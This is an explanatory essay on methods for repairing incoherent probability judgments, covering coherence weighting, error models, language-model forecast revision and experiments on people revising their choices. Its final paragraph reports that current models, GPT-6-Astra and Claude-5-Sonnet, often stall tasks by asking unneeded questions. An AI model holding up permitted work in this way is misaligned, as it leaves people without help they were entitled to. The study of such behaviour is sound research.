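For each kind of task, the researchers used a computer to assemble thousands of random groups of up to 100 people and tried all three formulas with β set to 1, 10 and 100. They repaired everyone's answers before averaging them, so any remaining gain came from the weights. They measured accuracy by average absolute error.

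On the general knowledge questions, equal weighting couldn't reduce this error. Every statement was either true or false, so people's errors on it were all in the same direction and couldn't cancel out. If two people give a true statement probabilities of 60% and 80%, their errors average 30 points, and their average answer of 70% is also wrong by 30 points. Coherence weighting cut the error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weighting, with the best result coming from the rank formula with β at 100 in groups of 100.

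The gain was more dependable when the students had answered related questions far apart. In that case, weighting beat equal weighting in more than 82% of groups of two and in every group of eleven. When related questions appeared together, it did better in more than 59% of groups of two, and did better every time only once groups reached 27 people.

On the turtle puzzle, weighting cut the error by up to 38.0%, with the linear formula, β set to 10, and groups of 100. Equal weighting already helped here, because some people guessed too high and others too low. In both tasks, most of the improvement came from the first ten or so people.

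The 21.4% and 38.0% figures are the best results among hundreds of combinations of formula, strength and group size, so an AI that had to choose its settings in advance should expect a smaller benefit. The simulated groups of 100 students also contained many copies of the same 28 or 30 people. The evidence that weighting usually helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

Weights based on people's coherence on other questions helped less, and on the general knowledge questions they made little difference.

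### Why weighting works, and when it backfires

Collins and colleagues offer two explanations for these results. In some tasks, such as the turtle puzzle, people reach the right answer by reasoning coherently. In others, such as the question about the first man on the Moon, coherence is only a sign that someone knows the answer.

The two explanations imply opposite ways of asking questions. If coherent reasoning produces the right answer, an AI should put related questions together and make their connections obvious, because helping people to be coherent will make them more accurate. If coherence is only a sign of knowledge, the AI should spread related questions out, so that people who don't know the answer are more likely to contradict themselves. Forecasting probably involves both, since a good forecaster has to know the relevant facts and combine them correctly. An AI would then have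 to choose between helping people give their best answers and finding out whose answers to trust.

Strong weighting is risky because someone who is certain of a wrong answer can be as coherent as someone who is right. On the general knowledge questions, raising β reduced the average error but made weighting slightly less likely to beat equal weighting in any one group. With a high β, the group's answer often came from one person who was both coherent and certain. That person was usually right, but when they were wrong, the group's answer was badly wrong too.

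In the turtle puzzle, the problem was instead that four of the 2,858 participants were coherent only because they answered 50% to everything. A group of 25 drawn from all the participants would include at least one of these four about 3% of the time, and a group of 100 about 13%. With β at 100, such a person could get as much weight as someone who had solved the puzzle. For participants who had to work out how common each gene was and which species its carriers belonged to, groups of 100 were therefore slightly less accurate than groups of 25, though still more accurate than with equal weighting.

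Adding people could also reduce accuracy under the linear formula with β at 1. On the general knowledge questions, accuracy peaked at about four people and then declined. The formula gives no weight to the least coherent person in a group, whatever the group's size. This excludes half of a group of two but only one person in a group of 50, so the weighting has less effect in larger groups.

Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula because it behaves more predictably and allows milder weighting. On the turtle puzzle, it did best with β at 10 in large groups, or with β at 100 in groups of roughly 10 to 25. They suggest excluding people who give the same answer to every question, but doubt that this would be enough. It may also exclude people who answer 50% throughout because they are honestly reporting their uncertainty. An AI could reduce the problem by choosing questions that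 can't all be coherently answered with 50%, such as the probabilities of A, B and "A or B".

### Forecasting for a group or speaking for it

Pettigrew mentions several uses for a combined opinion, including guiding medical research funding and publishing "the collective view of expert epidemiologists". Coherence weighting suits the first use better than the second. An expert's judgment deserves influence on a pandemic forecast only to the extent that it improves the forecast. But a report of what a group of experts believes is inaccurate if it leaves out those who are bad at arithmetic.

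Suppose an AI asks 100 residents of a town whether their river will flood next year. Sixty give a flood 70% and no flood 50%, and the other forty give 20% and 80%. Repair by squared distance changes the first group's answers to 60% and 40% and leaves the second group's unchanged. With equal weights, the average probability of a flood is then 44%. With exponential weights and β at 10, it falls to 31%, because the first group now gets only 27% of the total weight. The lower figure may be the better forecast if the coherent residents also know more about the river. But a council that read it as the town's opinion would greatly underestimate how worried people are.

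The same people might also lose influence repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues suspected that coherent people have more mental capacity or try harder. If so, an AI that always weighted people's judgments by coherence would give less say to those who find probability difficult or who answer in a hurry, even on questions about their own lives.

Equal weights are a better starting point for recording what a group believes, but the AI still has to check that its method keeps them equal. Averaging before rescaling gave Amira less influence than her assigned weight, and the one-step method gives less influence to people who skip questions. Repairing each person's answers first and then taking an ordinary average avoids the first problem, and also the second if everyone answers the same questions. Even then, the average may not match anyone's belief. No resident of the town gives a flood a 44% chance,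 before or after repair, so an accurate record would also include the split between sixty people at 60% and forty at 20%.

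## Can an AI infer the belief behind a noisy answer?

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, proposed treating a person's incoherent answers as evidence about coherent probabilities that the person holds but reports imperfectly. Surveyors handle measurement error in a similar way. Their measurements of angles and distances rarely fit together exactly, so they use geometry to find the positions that best explain them. An AI that works like this needs an error model, an assumption about how the underlying belief turns into the reported answer.

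### The person's belief and the state of the world

Lindley and colleagues imagine a coherent investigator, a role an AI could play, who hears the answers of a fallible subject. The investigator might use them to estimate the subject's own coherent probabilities, which they call the internal approach. Or the investigator might use them to update their own probabilities for the events, which they call the external approach. If π stands for the underlying probabilities and q for the stated ones, Bayes' theorem gives

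internal: P(π | q) ∝ P(q | π) × P(π)

external: P(A | q) ∝ P(q | A) × P(A),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(q | π) is the error model. P(q | A) is the chance that the person would give these answers if A is in fact going to happen, so it depends on how good a judge the person is.

Suppose someone gives A 60% and "not A" 30%. The second answer implies 70% for A, and the internal approach averages 60% and 70% on the log-odds scale to get 65%. For the external approach, suppose the AI starts at 50% and regards the person as a fairly good judge. The person's underlying probability is typically about 73% for events that happen and 27% for events that don't. The two answers are then more than three times as likely if A happens than if it doesn't, so the AI's probability for A rises to 77%.

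The two results can differ much more. Lindley and colleagues describe a meteorologist who always says 60% when it is going to rain and 40% when it isn't. An AI that knew this could be sure of rain on hearing "60%", but it would be wrong to report that the meteorologist was sure of rain. The internal approach is better for describing what someone believes, and the external approach is better for making an accurate forecast. They agree only if the AI would adopt the person's underlying probability as its own once it learned it.

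### The error model inside projection

Projection seems to need no theory of error, but Lindley and colleagues show that it follows from one. Suppose each answer equals the underlying probability plus a random error, that the errors are independent of each other, and that they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The probability of an error e is then proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²), where σ² is the error variance, or average squared error. Multiplying these probabilities together adds up the exponents. If the AI has no prior opinion about the underlying beliefs, the likeliest coherent ones are those that minimise

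(q₁ − π₁)²/σ₁² + … + (qₙ − πₙ)²/σₙ².

This is projection by squared distance, with each answer weighted by its reliability. If all the variances are equal, it is ordinary projection.

In the A/B example, the person may find "A or B" harder to judge than A or B alone. If that answer has four times the error variance of each of the others, the variances are in the ratio 1:1:4. Each answer changes in proportion to its variance, so A and B each fall by 3.3 points, one-sixth of the 20-point conflict, and "A or B" rises by 13.3 points, two-thirds of it. The repaired answers are 46.7%, 36.7% and 83.3%, compared with 43.3%, 33.3% and 76.7% when all three are equally reliable.

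The error model also shows how uncertain the repaired answers are. Here, repair reduces the error variance of A by only a sixth but that of "A or B" by two-thirds, because the two reliable answers provide a lot of information about the unreliable one.

An AI needs some way to estimate how reliable each answer is. Lindley and colleagues asked a subject for a range around each answer and treated its width as a measure of likely error. They connect reliability with how much an answer would change on further thought. Someone's 50% probability that a coin will land heads will hardly change, but their probability that a dropped drawing pin will land on its head could change a lot. In a companion report, *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, Brown and Lindley (1978) consider repairing incoherent judgments by making the largest changes to the answers that reflection would be most likely to shift.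 That comes closer to the aim of finding what a person would believe on reflection, but they admit that they have neither a full justification nor a specific procedure.

Judgments about reliability can also be incoherent, and repairing them would require further judgments about how reliable they are. Lindley and colleagues accept that this regress must stop somewhere, and they stop it by assuming that the investigator is coherent.

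The inferred belief also depends on the scale on which errors are assumed to be equally large. One subject gave probabilities for five causes of his own death that totalled 83% instead of 100%. If the errors are equally large in percentage points, each answer should rise by 3.4 points. If they are equally large in log-odds, answers near 50% can be off by more percentage points than answers near 0%, and the increases are about 6, 4, 1, 4 and 1 points.

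Errors can also be correlated because they share a cause. Lindley and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of an energy crisis at 70%, but also at 50% if new solar technology arrives and 80% if it doesn't, and who thinks the technology has an even chance of arriving. The last three figures imply a 65% chance of a crisis. If the errors are independent, the best estimate is 67%, and its error variance is a third of the direct answer's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best estimate is still 67%, but its error variance is two-thirds of the direct answer's. An AI that ignores correlation may therefore get a reasonable figure but be far too confident in it.

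Modeling correlated errors also prevents one opinion from being counted twice. In the A/B example, ordinary projection double-counts if the person who gave 70% for "A or B" also gives 30% for "neither". If they got the 30% by subtracting 70 from 100, both answers contain the same error, and an error model that includes this correlation gives the extra answer no influence.

A different formula applies when each answer is the frequency of an event in a separate set of cases that the person has observed. Hess and Levine prove that the most likely coherent beliefs then minimise the sum of the answers' reversed binary KL divergences, each weighted by the number of cases behind the answer. If the person's 50% for A and 40% for B came from separate sets of 40 past races, and the 70% for "A or B" came from another 10, the repaired beliefs would be about 45.4%, 35.8% and 81.2%. This is close to the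 result for normal errors with a fourfold difference in variance, because a quarter as many cases means roughly four times the variance.

### Errors that don't average out

These models assume that a person's answers would be right on average. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, show how random mistakes can instead push answers in a predictable direction. In their noise model, people estimate the probability of an event by counting remembered cases of it, but misread each memory with probability d. If P is the proportion of memories in which the event really occurred, the average report is

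(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

This pulls every answer towards 50%. Suppose a person's true beliefs about three options, exactly one of which must be true, are 70%, 20% and 10%, and that d is 10%. Out of 100 cases, the person correctly counts 63 of the 70 where the first option is true and wrongly counts 3 of the 30 where it is false, giving 66%. The average reports for the three options are 66%, 26% and 18%, which total 110%.

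Projection by squared distance subtracts a third of the excess from each report, giving about 63%, 23% and 15%. The first report was already too low, and projection lowers it further. An AI that knows the error model can reverse the error by calculating (report − d)/(1 − 2d), which recovers 70%, 20% and 10% exactly.

If the model is right, the AI can estimate d from the incoherence. The average reports for n options, exactly one of which must be true, total 1 + (n − 2)d, so a total of 110% for three options implies that d is 10%. With two options, the total is 100% whatever d is. If d is 10%, underlying beliefs of 70% and 30% would become reports of 66% and 34%. Projection would not correct these reports because they are already coherent.

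The model fits the answers of one group of the intelligence analysts. With a misreading rate of 27%, it predicts their total of 154% for the four tribes. It also predicts a total of 100% for "friendly" and "hostile", close to their actual 98%. But support theory explains the same pattern without assuming any misreading.

Costello and Watts tested their model more directly by asking students about the weather on a random day in Ireland. If a student's answers are coherent, the chance of cold, plus the chance of wind without cold, minus the chance of cold or wind, is zero. The model predicts an average of d for this and three similar sums, and 2d for two longer ones. Across 66 students, the four shorter sums averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, and the longer ones averaged 48.7 and 52.7. Two other sums, in which the errors should cancel out, averaged within 4 points of zero. The same students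 rated "A and B" as more likely than one of its parts 46% of the time.

The six sums also gave consistent estimates of each student's misreading rate, although some of that agreement was inevitable because the sums shared many answers. Students with higher estimated rates made more logical errors in their "and" and "or" judgments, as the model predicts.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pull towards 50% without any misreading. In their model, a person thinks of N cases, of which S contain the event. Reporting S/N would be rash if N is small, since one successful throw at a coconut doesn't show that every throw will succeed. So the person acts as if they had also seen β cases with the event and β without it, and reports (S + β)/(N + 2β). The average report is

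N/(N + 2β) × P + β/(N + 2β).

This is the noise model's formula with d = β/(N + 2β). Someone who thinks of eight cases and adds one of each kind has a d of 10%, so beliefs of 70%, 20% and 10% again lead to average reports of 66%, 26% and 18%. Someone who thinks of four cases and adds half a case of each kind gives the same averages.

The same calculation therefore undoes the average distortion in both models, but it is easier to justify in the noise model, where 66% is a mistake and the person would have said 70% with a better memory. In the Bayesian sampler, the person has considered only a few cases and sensibly adjusts their answer to 66%, so an AI that reported 70% would remove caution that the person had good reason to include.

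### When the error model is wrong

Suppose instead that the person's underlying beliefs were 60%, 23.6% and 16.4%, and that naming each option separately brought extra reasons to mind and raised its probability by a tenth, to the reported 66%, 26% and 18%. The table shows how far each method's results are from the person's underlying beliefs under each explanation, averaged over the three options.

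| Method | If the person misread memories | If naming options raised their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the reports alone | 6.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Projection by squared distance | 4.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Rescaling | 6.7 points | 0 points |
| Reversing the noise model | 0 points | 6.7 points |

Each method that assumes a particular source of error is perfect when that assumption is right, but does worse than leaving the reports alone when the other explanation is right. Projection is never perfect but helps in both cases. Part of this advantage is general, because the geometrical proof of the dominance theorem works for any point in the coherent set. If a person's underlying beliefs are coherent, projection therefore always reduces the total squared distance from them, whatever caused the errors. This gives an AI that isn't confident in its error model a good reason to use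 projection.

Even within the noise model, several explanations can fit the same answers. In the A/B example, a misreading rate of 20% for every question accounts for the 20-point conflict and gives underlying beliefs of 50%, 33.3% and 83.3%. But in later versions of the model, "and" and "or" questions can be noisier than simple ones, and in the Bayesian sampler, people can consider fewer cases when answering them. The table shows three pairs of error rates that fit the person's answers perfectly.

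| Error rate for A and B | Error rate for "A or B" | A | B | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| 10% | 23.3% | 50% | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| 0% | 25% | 50% | 40% | 90% |

More questions can rule out some of these combinations, but only if the AI has the right kind of error model. The pattern in Costello and Watts's sums doesn't establish that it does. Someone who answered 25% to every question would produce averages of 0, 25 and 50 points, almost exactly what the students produced. The students didn't do this, since their answers varied between questions, but an AI couldn't tell a distorted belief from no belief using the sums alone. Zhu and Griffiths make a similar point about constant answers in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They also found the same pattern in GPT-4 and three other language models from 2023, which suggests that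 the pattern doesn't depend on human memory.

Zhu and colleagues looked for questions on which the noise model and the Bayesian sampler disagree, such as conditional questions like how likely frost is on an icy day. In the noise model, a person counts two sets of misread memories and divides one count by the other. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines icy days directly, so the answer is no more distorted than any other. The models therefore make different predictions about certain combinations of answers when two events are closely related. The noise model predicts that these combinations average zero, but seven of the eight that Zhu and colleagues tested did not.

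The Bayesian sampler also best fitted the average answers of 40 of the 59 participants, compared with 18 for the noise model. In a second experiment, with less closely related events, it was best for 52 of 84. The spread of individual answers gave a less clear result. The Bayesian sampler did better on the assumption that people considered few cases, but with larger samples allowed, the two models did about equally well in the first experiment and the noise model fitted more people in the second. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a noise model in which people imagine icy days directly would match the Bayesian sampler's average predictions for every question. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people answer conditional questions in this direct way than that caution, rather than noise, distorts their answers.

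All these comparisons assume that people have coherent underlying probabilities. The researchers couldn't observe these, so they chose the coherent values that fitted best, using three free numbers for each pair of events. This constrained the fit, because the three numbers had to account for the answers to 20 different questions. But a good fit shows only that coherent beliefs could have produced the answers. Zhu and colleagues similarly caution that their model of the poker data is sufficient to explain the results but not necessary.

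Some findings don't fit either model in its simple form. People almost always give 100% when asked how likely something is to be water if it is H₂O, but a misreading rate of 25% would lower the average to about 75%. People also give lower probabilities when a question mentions unlikely examples. *The samplr package*, which describes software for simulating human judgment, lists this effect among the standard findings. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such examples influence which cases people think of first. Reversing a general pull towards 50% wouldn't correct for that influence.

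Models that don't assume underlying coherent probabilities can imply a different repair. In averaging models, people judge "A and B" by taking a weighted average of their answers for A and for B. The "and" answer would then add no information to the other two, so an AI should ignore it, whereas in the noise model it is separate evidence. Costello and Watts argue against pure averaging because it predicts errors on almost every "and" question, but people rarely make errors on some of these questions. An AI that infers preferences from people's choices also needs an error model, and several may fit the choices equally well.

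### What repeated questions can identify

Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces errors that change from one occasion to the next. If the errors are independent, averaging four answers halves their typical size. Averaging is especially useful before reversing an error model, because the reversal magnifies random error. With a misreading rate of 25%, it doubles the random error in each report, and a single report of 10% becomes an impossible belief of −30%. It is safer to look for the coherent beliefs whose predicted reports are closest to the actual ones. When the misreading rate d is zero, this method is ordinary projection.

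Asking the same questions again doesn't remove the pull towards 50%. If someone has beliefs of 70%, 20% and 10% and a misreading rate of 10%, their answers will average 66%, 26% and 18% however many times an AI asks. The AI would become more certain of these averages without getting closer to the beliefs. It has to compare answers to different, logically related questions to detect the distortion.

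An AI can learn more from the spread of repeated answers than from their average. Suppose two people both believe that an event has a 70% chance, and both consider eight cases each time they answer. One follows the Bayesian sampler with β = 1, and the other misreads 10% of cases. Both average 66%, but the first person's answers typically vary by about 13 points and the second's by about 17. The first person never answers below 10% or above 90%, while the second occasionally answers 0% or 100%. With enough answers, an AI could tell the two people apart and also estimate N and β separately.

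Inferring the belief would be harder with real people. Zhu and Griffiths report that answers near 50% vary more than answers near 0% or 100%, in both people and language models. The Bayesian sampler predicts this, but so does a noise model in which people draw a fresh sample of memories each time. Rounding hides finer differences between answers. About 55% of the answers in Costello and Watts's experiments were multiples of five.

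People also remember their earlier answers, so Lindley and colleagues doubted that repeated judgments from one person could generally be independent. Someone who repeats an answer from memory will look very consistent, and an AI might conclude that they had considered many cases. Separate runs of a language model don't have this problem, because each run starts without the earlier answers.

An AI could instead try to measure a person's error rate on questions where it already knows what they believe, such as the chance of rolling a six. But Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may work out probabilities for dice and coins by reasoning, not by recalling or imagining cases. Someone who correctly says "one in six" might still give an answer about an election that distorts what they believe, so their error rate on dice would be a poor guide to how much the AI should correct their other answers.

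## Can reasons, or the person, settle which judgment should change?

An AI can use an error model to infer from the numbers how a person probably went wrong. The person's reasons sometimes show this directly. Suppose the person in the A/B example took 50% for A and 40% for B from several recent polls, but gave 70% for "A or B" because they thought the question was about winning in the first round. The 70% answers a different question, so the AI should discard it and use 90%. Suppose instead that the 70% came from records showing that outsiders win three in ten races of this kind, while the figures for A and B were guesses. The AI should then keep the 70% and lower the other two. Projection with equal weights gives 76.7% in both cases, because it doesn't depend on where the numbers came from.

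Reasons can also show that the nearest coherent answers are far from the right ones. Mandel (2015) used problems like the following in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*. Half of a population belongs to group A and half to group B, and 42% of group A smoke, compared with 2% of group B. The task is to estimate how likely a smoker is to belong to each group. If each group has 100 people, 44 people smoke in total and 42 of them are in group A, so the right answers are about 95% and 5%. Many people instead give figures close to 42% and 2%, which are the chances that a member of each group smokes.

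Those two answers total 44%, and projection by squared distance changes them to 70% and 30%. An AI that knew the person had reversed the question could apply Bayes' theorem to the same figures and get 95% and 5%. Rescaling the two answers to total 100% would also give the right answer here, but only because the groups are the same size.

### Giving a model the reasoning behind each forecast

Yuan and colleagues tested whether reasons help repair a language model's forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could search the web, separately answered each original question and about six related questions with known logical links to it. For each, it gave a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties.

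The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the forecasts. For each group of linked questions, it received the wording, the probabilities and the reasoning, and predicted "yes" or "no" for each event. The probability it assigned to "yes" became the new forecast. Training gave roughly equal weight to a low Brier score on the original questions, coherence within each group, and closeness to the original forecasts.

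The test used 1,587 questions published after both models' training data ended. The trained model lowered the average Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Projection lowered the score by 2.8%. The test scored only the original question in each group, so the dominance theorem didn't guarantee that projection would improve the score.

The table compares these results with several variations. The last column covers questions whose probabilities should total 100%.

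| Method | Had the reasoning | Had related questions | Change in Brier score | Change in incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Yes | Yes | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | No | Yes | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model with ten forecasts of one question | Yes | No | −8.9% | −58% |
| Trained model with no penalty for incoherence | Yes | Yes | −9.7% | −52% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with the reasoning | Yes | Yes | −5.8% | −18% |
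| Untrained GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the numbers | No | Yes | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts of one question | No | No | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection | No | Yes | −2.8% | −100% |

Most of the trained model's gain came from the reasoning. Without it, a model trained the same way on past outcomes did no better than projection, which needs no training.

When untrained GPT-5.1 received the questions, the probabilities and a list of the rules the probabilities had to obey, it made the forecasts perfectly coherent but 4.0% less accurate than the originals. When it also received the reasoning, it made them 5.8% more accurate but removed little of the incoherence. Only the first set of instructions demanded exact coherence, though, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that forecasts are better because a language model has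 made them consistent.

The experiment provides less evidence that reasons show which of two conflicting answers is wrong. When the trained model received ten forecasts of a single question, with their reasoning, it improved accuracy by 8.9%, almost as much as when it had the related questions. Removing the penalty for incoherence made no significant difference to accuracy. The related questions and the penalty made the forecasts much more coherent, but something else seems to have made them more accurate.

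Pooling evidence is a likely source of the gain in accuracy. In Yuan and colleagues' election example, the forecast that a candidate will win by at least 1% might be based on party politics, while the forecast that the candidate will win by at least 5% might be based on the economy and the polls. A model with both explanations has more evidence than either forecast used, so it can improve both without working out which one was mistaken. Averaging ten forecasts, with no reasoning, improved accuracy by 6.6%, and the trained model's advantage over averaging could be due to chance.

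### What a test on people would need

These were all machine forecasts, and GPT-5.1 wrote out its reasons every time. People's explanations may be shorter, and some may invent a reason only when asked. Mongin (2017) reviews a few experiments from the 1970s in which researchers asked people for the reasons behind their choices and used those reasons to judge whether the choices were rational. He recommends that decision theorists consider using this neglected method again.

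To test this on human probability judgments, researchers would have to collect a reason with each answer, before anyone pointed out a contradiction. Once the outcomes were known, they could compare projection, a model given only the numbers, and a model given both the numbers and the reasons.

Researchers would also need a comparison with a model that had the questions but none of the person's answers. A well-informed AI could beat projection by replacing the person's forecast with its own, without repairing the person's judgments at all. Another useful check would be to give the model someone else's reasons. If those improved accuracy just as much, the person's own reasons would be helping by providing general information about the topic rather than by explaining that person's mistakes.

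To find out whether reasons also help an AI describe what someone believes, researchers would have to ask each person which of their conflicting answers they stand by, and check whether the AI chose the same one.

### Letting people revise their own choices

An AI could also ask the person which judgment should change. The main experiments on this are about choices between lotteries, not probability judgments, so they are indirect evidence about how people would repair their beliefs.

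In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first showed 110 people, mostly students, six general rules of consistent choice. One is that if you choose black from black, grey and white, you should also choose black when white isn't available. For each rule, people decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. The participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them.

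For example, black might offer a 20% chance of $10, grey a 40% chance of $6 and white a 20% chance of $7. Someone who chose black from all three, but grey when white was missing, broke the rule. If they had adopted that rule earlier, they saw it side by side with their choices. They could then change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

People adopted the rules about 85% of the time, but those who adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, which people adopted only about 10% of the time. One of these opposites required a person who chose black from all three options to choose grey when offered only black and grey. The table shows what people did about their violations of rules they had adopted. In the few remaining cases in each row, they made some other change.

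| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Removing an option (as in the example) | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The overall figure is 47%, but it varies widely between the rules. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data, taking into account that many of the violations came from the same people. It found that people were reliably more willing to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules. These were the rule about removing an option and transitivity, which forbids preference cycles.

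Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about removing an option. People who had adopted the rule and broken it revised 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The same calculation for the original laboratory experiment gives 71% and 17%. The effect is real, but if an AI pointed out this kind of conflict to people online, most of them might change nothing.

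### When people keep their violations

Independence is the rule people most famously refuse to follow. In the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between two options in a lottery with 100 tickets. Option S pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 11. Option R pays nothing on ticket 1 and £5 million on tickets 2 to 11. Tickets 12 to 100 pay £1 million under both options. In a second version, those 89 tickets pay nothing under either option. Under independence, this change shouldn't affect anyone's choice, because it is the same for both options. But many people choose S in the first version, where it guarantees £1 million, and R in the second.

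Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave 29 people a version of this problem with imaginary payoffs. People who broke the rule read an argument for following it, and vice versa. Everyone then chose again, and breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. In a recent replication with real payments, 60 of 147 people broke the rule before reading the arguments and 61 did so afterwards.

*Reconsidering mistakes* treats these results as consistent with Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, in which people changed their choices to fit independence in only about a third of cases. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) explains that the methods also differ, since Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to endorse a rule in the abstract before showing them their violations, while the other approach confronts people with their choices directly.

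It isn't clear why people stand by choices that violate some rules but not others. They may have considered independence and rejected it, or they may not see how a complicated rule applies to their choices. Bayle and colleagues discuss both possibilities. So when someone refuses to change a choice, an AI can't assume either that they misunderstood the rule or that they thought it through. It could find out more by asking them to explain the rule in their own words.

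The additivity rule in the A/B example is much simpler, and most people would probably accept it once they saw it, as they did the rule about removing an option. But they could accept it and still not know which of the three figures to change. Someone who sees only that 50 and 40 don't add up to 70 may change whichever number is easiest. It would help to remind them of the reason they gave for each answer, and to show them what chance each repair leaves for the other candidates.

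### Teaching people to be coherent

Training can prevent some contradictions. Mandel gave 43 trainee intelligence analysts eight problems like the one about smokers, taught them a short lesson, and then gave them eight more of equal difficulty. In the lesson, they learned to draw a tree diagram that splits an imaginary population into groups and shows how many people are in each. They also compared their answers with the correct ones and learned that the probabilities of two opposite hypotheses must total 100%.

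| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of the two probabilities | 91% | 99% |
| Analysts whose totals were consistently 100% | 54% | 83% |
| Analysts who always chose the group they had rated likelier | 53% | 83% |

The second row leaves out three analysts who had mostly answered 50% for both groups before the lesson, and so were coherent without having solved the problems. The third row covers a separate question, where analysts had to say which group the person belonged to. Before the lesson, nearly half of them had at least once chosen the group they had just rated less likely. The lesson didn't mention such choices, so its benefit seems to have spread beyond what it taught.

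The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The analysts also gave the two probabilities one after the other, which made it easy to subtract the first from 100 to get the second. But their answers moved closer to those from Bayes' theorem too, so many had probably learned more than subtraction. Mandel tested them only immediately after the lesson, but describes earlier experiments in which the benefits of similar training lasted five weeks to three months.

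An AI could apply the same idea by asking the person in the A/B example to imagine 100 such races and divide the wins among A, B and everyone else. If they gave 50 to A and 40 to B, they would see that only 10 were left and might reconsider. But this format forces the answers to be coherent, so the AI would not learn that the person would have given "A or B" 70%, which may be the answer that reflects what they know about outsiders. The AI could avoid this by asking the separate questions first and keeping those answers.

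### How asking can change the answer

People may adopt a correction because the AI suggested it. Nielsen and Rehbeck used the opposite rules to check for this, and in the laboratory people were much less willing to change their choices to fit them. But in their online experiment with 500 people, which tested only independence, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. At least some of these revisions probably came from confusion or from going along with whatever rule was on the screen.

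Arguments can push people in either direction. In the replication with 147 people, the number who broke independence hardly changed, but many individuals switched. Of the 60 who had broken the rule, 32 followed it after reading an argument for it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading an argument against it. If an AI had presented only one of these arguments, its conclusion about whether people want to follow independence would have depended on which one it chose.

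People may also revise an answer to avoid looking inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to reduce this pressure by using neutral wording, allowing people to leave conflicts alone, and showing them only rules they had already adopted, so that people were in effect giving themselves advice. Even so, less reflective people were more likely to change their choices to fit the rule. In the online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their choices and dropped the rule about equally often (27% and 30%).

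This could mean that the lower scorers were deferring to the rule. But they showed no such tendency with the opposite rule, so they may have found independence a useful guide to choices they weren't sure about. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had "troubled me most". In either case, a person's agreement is weak evidence that they have thought about a repair, and it doesn't settle whether the repaired belief is really their own.

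The order in which an AI raises conflicts also matters, partly because people get tired. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise their choices under a rule, and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of letting a rule choose. They adopted more rules and so had more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. An AI that worked through a long list would get careful answers about the first few conflicts but might mistake fatigue for conviction on the rest.

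Order can also change the result for someone who never tires. Suppose the person in the A/B example also gives "neither" a 20% chance, so there are now two conflicts. Suppose they resolve the first conflict they see by changing "A or B", and then treat that figure as settled.

| First conflict shown | A | B | "A or B" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B don't match "A or B" | 50% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
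| "A or B" and "neither" don't total 100% | 45% | 35% | 80% | 20% |

A contract that pays £100 if neither candidate wins would be worth £10 to the person in the first case and £20 in the second. The AI can avoid this by showing all the linked answers together and letting the person change any of them. If there are too many to show at once, it could raise the conflicts again later in a different order and treat any figure that changes as unsettled.

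### When a question is worth asking

Because questions take time and can influence the answer, an AI should ask only when the answer would make a difference. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test. The AI should act if some action is acceptable under every possible version of the person's preferences. It should ask if each version allows an acceptable action but no single action suits them all. If no action meets all the person's requirements, it should propose the permitted change to them that sacrifices the least.

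The person's three answers in the A/B example can't all be kept. If changes are measured by their squared size, the smallest repair is projection, but an assistant may not need to settle on one repair before it gives advice. The repairs that change the answers by the fewest total percentage points give "neither" a chance of between 10% and 30%, so the contract is worth between £10 and £30. If it costs £5, the assistant can recommend it without asking the person anything, and if it costs £40, the assistant can advise against it. The advice depends on which answer the person would change only if the price is between £10 and £30, such as the £20 in the original example.

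Current models often ask when they don't need to. Li and colleagues gave several models 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. In half of the tasks, the models should have acted without asking. GPT-6-Astra's decision was wrong or unreadable in 321 tasks, and in 303 of these it should have acted without asking. The same was true of 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors.

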